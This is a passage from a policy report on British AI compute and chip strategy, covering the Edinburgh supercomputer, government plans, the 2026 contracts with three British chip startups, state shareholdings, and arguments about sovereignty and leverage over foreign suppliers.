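The other half of the £900 million plan, the exascale computer, went badly. In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh as the site. In a procurement notice, UKRI (2023), the state's research funding agency, valued the hardware at £296 million to £348 million, in two phases. The first, due by December 2025, would provide a quarter of the full capacity.

Edinburgh's computer was a different kind of machine from Isambard-AI, although both are described using the word "exaflop", which means a billion billion calculations a second. Isambard-AI can do 21 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, which are imprecise but good enough for much AI work. Simulating the climate or a jet engine usually requires more precise 64-bit numbers, and with those Isambard-AI reaches only about a quarter of an exaflop. Edinburgh's computer was to reach a full exaflop with 64-bit numbers.

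In August 2024, weeks after Graphcore's sale, the new Labour government shelved plans to spend £800 million on the Edinburgh supercomputer and a further £500 million on the AIRR, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The £300 million for the AIRR's first two machines was not cut because the government had already distributed it, The Herald reported. Edinburgh had already built a £31 million facility for the supercomputer, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science’s HS2 moment*.

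Kyle told a parliamentary committee that November that the project "did not exist in the first place", because the Conservatives had never allocated any money to it (Times Higher Education, *Kyle: Edinburgh supercomputer ‘did not exist’ without funding*, 2024). UKRI's notice partly supports him, since it described the funding as subject to approval of a business case. But the university had relied on a public promise when it spent £31 million, and scientists had been hearing similar promises for years. techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* traces the first government commitment to an exascale computer to 2018. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, called for a long-term vision that would outlast political whims.

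Ten months later, the government revived the project in its 2025 spending review, which set aside up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in early 2027. Researchers will get the machine more than a year later than originally planned, and in the meantime most of the country's public research computers are reaching the end of their working lives.

The £500 million cut from the AIRR mattered more to AI chip companies than the Edinburgh machine did. Calleja had expected government money to make Dawn ten times more powerful by the end of 2024. Cambridge instead received £36 million for a sixfold increase by spring 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer*. The cut came too late to affect Graphcore's sale, but it shows why small suppliers find the state a difficult customer. A startup with nine months' cash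 cannot wait two years for a government to change its mind, as Nvidia can.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Soon after taking office, Kyle had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for AI. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations. Clifford divided the compute that Britain needs into three parts:

- Sovereign compute is "owned and/or allocated by the public sector". The state can direct it to national priorities, such as research or critical services when the market is in trouble.
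- Domestic compute is in Britain, but private companies own and run it.
- International compute is in friendly countries, and Britain gets access through agreements with them.

He expected the sovereign part to be the smallest. His definition depends on who decides how a machine is used, not on who designed its chips or could cut off the supply. Isambard-AI clearly qualifies. The words "and/or" mean a privately owned machine could qualify too, as long as officials decide who gets time on it.

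Clifford recommended making the AIRR at least 20 times larger by 2030, an expansion he described as a need to "run to stand still". He assumed that by then each pound spent on GPUs would buy eight times as much computing, so the expansion would need only about two and a half times the money. He also assumed that AI's computing needs would keep growing fourfold every year, or roughly a thousandfold over five years. A twentyfold increase would let British researchers train several models a year, but they would still fall further behind the leading companies.

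His best-known phrase is that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He meant that it needs "national champions", companies at the forefront of AI that give the country income from the technology and influence over it. He did not think the market would fund a new challenger on its own, and cited Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's development board in the 1960s as models for a more active state. He proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in companies, form joint ventures with them, and offer them data, computing time and help recruiting from abroad. It could also promise to buy products in advance.

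The plan does not make clear whether a champion must be British-owned. Clifford counted DeepMind, which Google owns, among the country's "local AI winners", and in the foreword Kyle listed Arm among Britain's pioneering firms. By that standard Graphcore could still be a British success under SoftBank. If a champion must be British-owned, two of the government's best examples, DeepMind and Arm, no longer qualify.

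Clifford's position on hardware was closer to Toon's than that of the 2023 buyers had been. He wanted the AIRR to use a range of suppliers and suggested reserving parts of national supercomputers for new kinds of chip. He wrote that the government should look to support British companies that could demonstrate better performance, security or sustainability, but he did not propose a fixed share of the budget for them. The UK Government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* accepted the twentyfold target and promised a new supercomputing facility.

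### The Compute Roadmap

In July 2025, ministers committed up to £2 billion by 2030 in the UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), including the £750 million for Edinburgh and more than £1 billion to raise the AIRR from 21 AI exaflops to 420. At the price of Isambard-AI, that increase would cost about £4.3 billion. The budget is therefore sufficient only if computing falls to roughly a quarter of that price, which is well within Clifford's assumption.

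That target could disadvantage British chip companies. Officials who have to reach 420 exaflops on a fixed budget will want the most computing power per pound, which a large supplier will usually offer. Ministers did promise to reserve "a portion" of the AIRR for novel chips and software, but gave no percentage.

They also promised to change how the state tests hardware. Buyers of supercomputers compare rival machines by running standard programs on them. If those programs were written for GPUs, buyers can reject an unusual chip before trying it on work that suits it. UKRI is to build a public library of tests based on real research, with advice from researchers and hardware companies. Successful British products would go from trials in national supercomputing centres to large private data centres in "AI Growth Zones", areas where the government speeds up planning and power connections. Ministers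 imagined one zone running entirely on British-designed chips, systems and software. Such a scheme would have suited Graphcore in 2021, when it had a finished chip and plenty of money but few customers.

Neither the plan nor the roadmap names Graphcore, and neither is evidence that its sale changed government policy. The roadmap mentions Arm and a "growing network" of chip startups.

### Control over use and control over supply

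Public ownership of a machine like Isambard-AI gives Britain no control over the supply of parts. If the United States banned exports of AI chips to Britain, the machine would keep running and British officials would still decide who used it. But spare parts and software updates might stop, and Britain could not buy a successor from Nvidia when the machine wore out. The Future of Compute panel put the typical life of such hardware at five to seven years, so owning the machine would give Britain time to look for another supplier, if one existed.

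Renting offers less protection. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) describes how Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for every customer in the world in June 2026, days after launching them. The American government had banned foreign nationals from using them. Hazell concludes that when a country rents its AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". He works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, so he has an interest in the argument, but the incident supports him, because a British company running an open model on Isambard-AI that week would not have been affected.

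Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's chips, Dawn used Intel's, and Dell built Dawn's successor, Zenith, with AMD. Calleja's policy of buying from several suppliers protects Britain if one of these companies raises its prices or falls behind, but it would not help against a US export ban, because all of them are American.

The government replies that it never aimed for self-sufficiency. In the roadmap, ministers defined sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", with machines in Britain but suppliers from any country. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in June 2026 that a country needs enough leverage to make its own choices but does not need to own every layer of the technology. Hazell adds that neither the United States nor China owns every layer.

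That is true, and IPUs would not have changed it, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. But dependence between countries can be very unequal. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling to Britain, and Britain has little to withhold in return. The obvious thing to withhold is Arm's chip designs, but SoftBank controls Arm, and a British export ban would also disrupt the supply of chips that Britain buys.

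Narayan's standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because leverage requires having something that other countries depend on. Isambard-AI is valuable to British researchers, but no other country relies on it. A British chip that foreign data centres needed would give the government leverage.

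## The state as investor in and buyer of British AI chips

In December 2026 the British government announced contracts to buy AI chips for a public supercomputer from three British startups, none of them Graphcore. This was roughly what Toon had asked for in 2023. The government had already bought shares in two of the three startups.

### How an Advance Market Commitment works

The government is buying the chips through an Advance Market Commitment (AMC), a promise to purchase a product that is not yet on the market if it meets requirements set in advance. A new chip company takes two large risks. The chip may not work as well as intended, and customers may not buy it even if it does. An AMC reduces the second risk but leaves the first with the company.

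Suppose a startup needs £60 million to develop a chip. It has a 50 per cent chance of making the chip work and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of finding enough customers to earn £200 million. The expected return is a quarter of £200 million, or £50 million, so a sensible investor declines. Now suppose the government promises an order that will earn the company another £50 million if the chip works, but pays nothing if it fails. That adds £25 million to the expected return, bringing it to £75 million, so the project is worth funding.

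The buyer pays only for working chips, so the startup still has to find the £60 million, though it can show investors the promise. The government also has to set the right standard. According to the notes to its June 2026 press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the AMC would buy hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". If the government fixes that standard when it signs, Nvidia may have overtaken the chips by the time they arrive, but if it keeps raising the standard, the promise is worth less to the startup.

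Graphcore would probably have failed such a test in 2023. Its chip was already on sale, and XPU.pub judged it no better than Nvidia's overall. An AMC might have helped more around 2017, when Graphcore was still looking for its first customer.

### From £100 million to three contracts

In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, Narayan (2025) wrote that the government would act as a "first customer" for British AI hardware companies. It would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence and a performance benchmark. On 8 June 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which raised the sum to £150 million, "to be awarded this summer".

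The companies had to wait until 6 December. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The department expects more than 450 new jobs to follow.

All three companies design hardware for inference, which means running trained models. The main limit on inference speed is usually how fast the chip can read from memory. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token. If the weights fill 14 gigabytes and the chip can read 2,800 gigabytes a second, a single user gets at most 200 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

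Graphcore put memory on the chip itself, where it was fast but small. Fractile stacks DRAM, the dense memory found in ordinary computers, directly on top of the processor. Fractile wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted in Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026), that this is much faster than the memory GPUs use and still has room for the largest models. OLIX is developing a family of chips that each handle one part of the work. Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out, uses light to do the calculations.

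Fractile's claims are still untested in the market. It has not shipped a commercial product and plans to launch its first chip in 2027, according to *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026).

The three contracts are worth about £49 million each on average, more than 20 times Graphcore's revenue in 2022. But the three companies may not have equal shares, and the payments may be spread over several years, since the supercomputer is not due until 2030. Over four years, £49 million would be about £12 million a year, still more than five times Graphcore's 2022 revenue. A contract of that size would not have kept Graphcore going for long, though, because all three together are worth less than the company lost in 2022.

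### The rest of the AI Hardware Plan

The chips will go into a new £750 million supercomputer for the AIRR, separate from the Edinburgh machine, which has the same budget. Ministers call it "heterogeneous", meaning it will combine several kinds of processor and use each for the work it does best. They have set aside £400 million of the budget for specialised chips, made up of the AMC and a further £250 million for other designs as they mature. That leaves £350 million for everything else, presumably including many conventional GPUs.

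A computer that mixes chip types suits a new chipmaker, whose chip then doesn't have to do everything. Graphcore's IPU was better than a GPU at some tasks and worse at others, which is a disadvantage when a buyer wants one type of chip for the whole machine. But a mixed machine needs software that sends each job to the right chip. Callosum, the first company to receive investment from the Sovereign AI Fund, works on this problem.

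The plan also includes £120 million for developing and testing new hardware and £80 million for skills. Part of the hardware money pays to expand the Scaling Inference Lab, where startups can run their chips in complete systems on real AI workloads. In December the government added £9.8 million for a machine at Durham University on which British companies can demonstrate their chips to customers and investors. This is close to the small, low-risk trial that British researchers never gave the IPU on the AIRR.

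The state-owned British Business Bank will invest up to £150 million in a fund run by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm. This is the bank's largest fund investment to date. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, is a partner at Playground, which is to open its first office outside the United States in Britain. In June the deal still depended on due diligence and legal negotiations. The investment partly addresses Toon's complaint about British growth capital, although the government has chosen an American firm to decide where the money goes.

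These items total about £1.1 billion, the plan's advertised figure, and the supercomputer accounts for roughly two thirds of it. The Sovereign AI Fund's £500 million is in addition to this total.

Kendall wanted Britain to win 5 per cent of the world market for AI chips, a share she put at $50 billion a year, or about £37 billion. That looks very optimistic. A study her department published on the same day found that the whole British semiconductor sector had revenue of £10.6 billion in 2024/25. Even in the study's high-growth scenario, revenue reaches only about £17 billion in 2030. The size of the market is also uncertain. The press release forecast $1 trillion for AI chips in the early 2030s, while the plan gave a similar figure for all semiconductors.

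Keir Starmer announced the plan as prime minister, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The government changed in July, but the new one kept the plan, its headline sums and Narayan as AI minister. Responsibility for the plan moved from Kendall's science and technology department to the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That reorganisation may explain some of the delay to the AMC.

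The government's language changed more than its policy. Ministers now present chips as part of a campaign to "reindustrialise" the country, and the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months* (2026) lists the AMC under the heading "Buying British". The £300 million is hard to check because, as EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026) points out, the government has not shown how contracts, research money, existing programmes and private investment add up to it. The total also includes an order for Fractile's chips, which are not yet on the market, so "delivered" is an overstatement.

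### The state as a shareholder

The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in young AI companies, as a venture capital firm would. OLIX was the fifth company it invested in. James Dacombe founded OLIX in 2024, and it raised $220 million in its first large round early in 2026. The state joined the next round, which the company announced on 30 July. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes the round only as "nine-figure" and does not name a lead investor or give the size of the state's stake.

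Walter Goodwin founded Fractile in 2022 while he was a doctoral student at Oxford. On 11 November the company announced a funding round of $720 million, or about £540 million, at a valuation of $7 billion. These are the company's own figures, quoted by Evertiq, and they are consistent with the "more than £500 million" and "over £5 billion" in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The American firms Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint led the round. The Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank took part alongside at least 13 other investors.

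The $7 billion valuation includes the new money, so investors in the round bought only about a tenth of the company, assuming all the shares were new. The state's two investors hold part of that tenth. They could make a good profit if Fractile succeeds, but they could not outvote the other shareholders on a sale.

Fractile raised slightly more in this one round than Graphcore did from all its investors in eight years as an independent company. A British chip designer can now raise a large sum before selling anything. But AI hardware is booming, and investors valued Fractile at only about $1 billion as recently as May, so the round is weak evidence of what Graphcore could have raised in 2023. It also isn't evidence that British institutions have become bolder, since the lead investors were American. The state's help probably mattered less to Fractile than it would to a company that private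 investors were ignoring.

Fractile has hired engineers from Graphcore, according to The Next Web (2026), and is expanding in Bristol, where OLIX also has an office. Some of Graphcore's expertise has therefore stayed in Britain, in companies that SoftBank does not own. Toon had predicted that Graphcore would help produce other British hardware companies, as Arm had.

The fund's published test for being British is loose. A company must have a "meaningful presence" in the country, which can mean that its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large part of its staff are there. Any one of these is enough, and British ownership is not one of the criteria. Graphcore would pass under SoftBank because its headquarters are in Bristol.

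### Objections to the plan

The plan does not reserve any chip purchases for British companies. Raconteur noted in June that ministers only "want" British chips in the supercomputer and call British firms "well placed to compete" for the AMC. Ministers did not mention even that advantage for the further £250 million. British companies went on to win all of the AMC. Open competition also helps the winners, because a foreign customer learns more from an order that a company won on performance than from one it got for being British. British companies will find the £250 million harder to win, since larger foreign suppliers may want it too.

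Raconteur also pointed out that foreign-owned companies can benefit, and ministers write in the plan that they want to attract work from "both UK and internationally headquartered firms". They describe Arm as "a UK technology success story" and make it a partner in their skills programme, but their profile of the company does not mention that SoftBank controls it. Their list of leading AI hardware startups names Fractile, OLIX, Lumai, Oriole Networks and Salience Labs, but not Graphcore, which SoftBank also owns. By 2026 Graphcore was hardly a startup, but it was still one of the country's larger AI chip employers.

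The sums are small compared with private spending. The entire £1.1 billion is about 0.3 per cent of the $500 billion that SoftBank and its partners have announced for Stargate, and SoftBank's single payment to Graphcore in April 2026 was more than twice the value of the AMC. Joost Verbek of Oriole Networks, which is developing optical links between chips, told Raconteur that the amount matters less for now than the direction of policy, though staying competitive would take sustained investment, particularly in large-scale deployment. He said the key change for companies like his is that the government is becoming a customer as well as an investor. His company benefits from the plan, but he has a point about customers, because a first order of £49 million can change a startup's prospects even if it is tiny relative to the world market.

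An ordinary purchase or minority stake does not stop a company from being sold abroad. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) presents the purchases as an attempt to keep companies in Britain after it lost Graphcore to SoftBank and another chip designer, Alphawave, to the American company Qualcomm. Graphcore was running out of money and had few alternatives. Orders can help prevent that kind of sale, because a company with customers can turn down a poor offer. But Arm was profitable when SoftBank bought it, and its success made it attractive. If the policy works, foreign buyers will be more interested in Fractile and OLIX, and the American investors who own much of Fractile will eventually want to sell their shares.

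Ministers could still block a sale on national security grounds, a power they chose not to use for Graphcore. When they invest, they could also ask for a special share that lets them veto a sale, but other investors would probably pay less for a company they could not freely sell.

The government also has a conflict of interest, because it now owns part of Fractile and OLIX and will have to judge whether their chips are good enough to buy. Rejecting the chips would reduce the value of its shares and embarrass the ministers who praised the companies. Independent tests with published results would make it harder for the government to lower its standard quietly.

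### Leverage and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Narayan answers worries about ownership with the argument he made in June, that sovereignty means having leverage rather than owning every layer of AI. Hazell reports that he had in mind the technologies that matter for national security, economic progress and human dignity. When the state invested in OLIX, he said "countries that build chips will build leverage".

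For this to work, other countries must need British chips, and the British government must be able to withhold them. Foreign ownership would not necessarily stop the government from doing so, because some chip exports from Britain need a government licence, whoever owns the exporter. The plan promises to help startups apply for one. Britain's leverage would weaken if a foreign owner moved the design work abroad. Britain would also share this leverage with whichever country manufactures the chips, and the plan acknowledges that only a few places have the most advanced factories. For now, the bigger problem is that no foreign data centre depends on a chip from Fractile, OLIX or Lumai.

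Advocates of sovereign AI often cite Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models that the American company Anthropic switched off worldwide in June 2026 in response to a US export order. The order applied even to Anthropic's own staff overseas. Anthropic did not try to separate permitted users from the rest, and the models also disappeared from the big cloud services. The company objected that the government had given it little detail and that it had seen no evidence of a serious flaw. The models were still unavailable when Hazell wrote about them, though Anthropic had introduced newer versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, by November.

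British companies that had begun to build on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight because of a decision in Washington, so the danger is real. British chips such as Fractile's would not have restored that access, because running a model requires a copy of its weights, and Anthropic does not release them.

They needed another model that nobody abroad could switch off. Hazell's example is Lumen Sovereign, a coding model that the British company Cosine is developing with support from the state's Sovereign AI programme. BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems are among the companies helping to shape it. Cosine was aiming to deliver it in late 2026. Such a model could run on Nvidia chips that Britain already owns.

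British chips would protect the country against a refusal to sell it new hardware, which is a slower threat. They might also discourage an order like the one in June, but only if American companies relied on them and a British government was prepared to stop supplying an ally.
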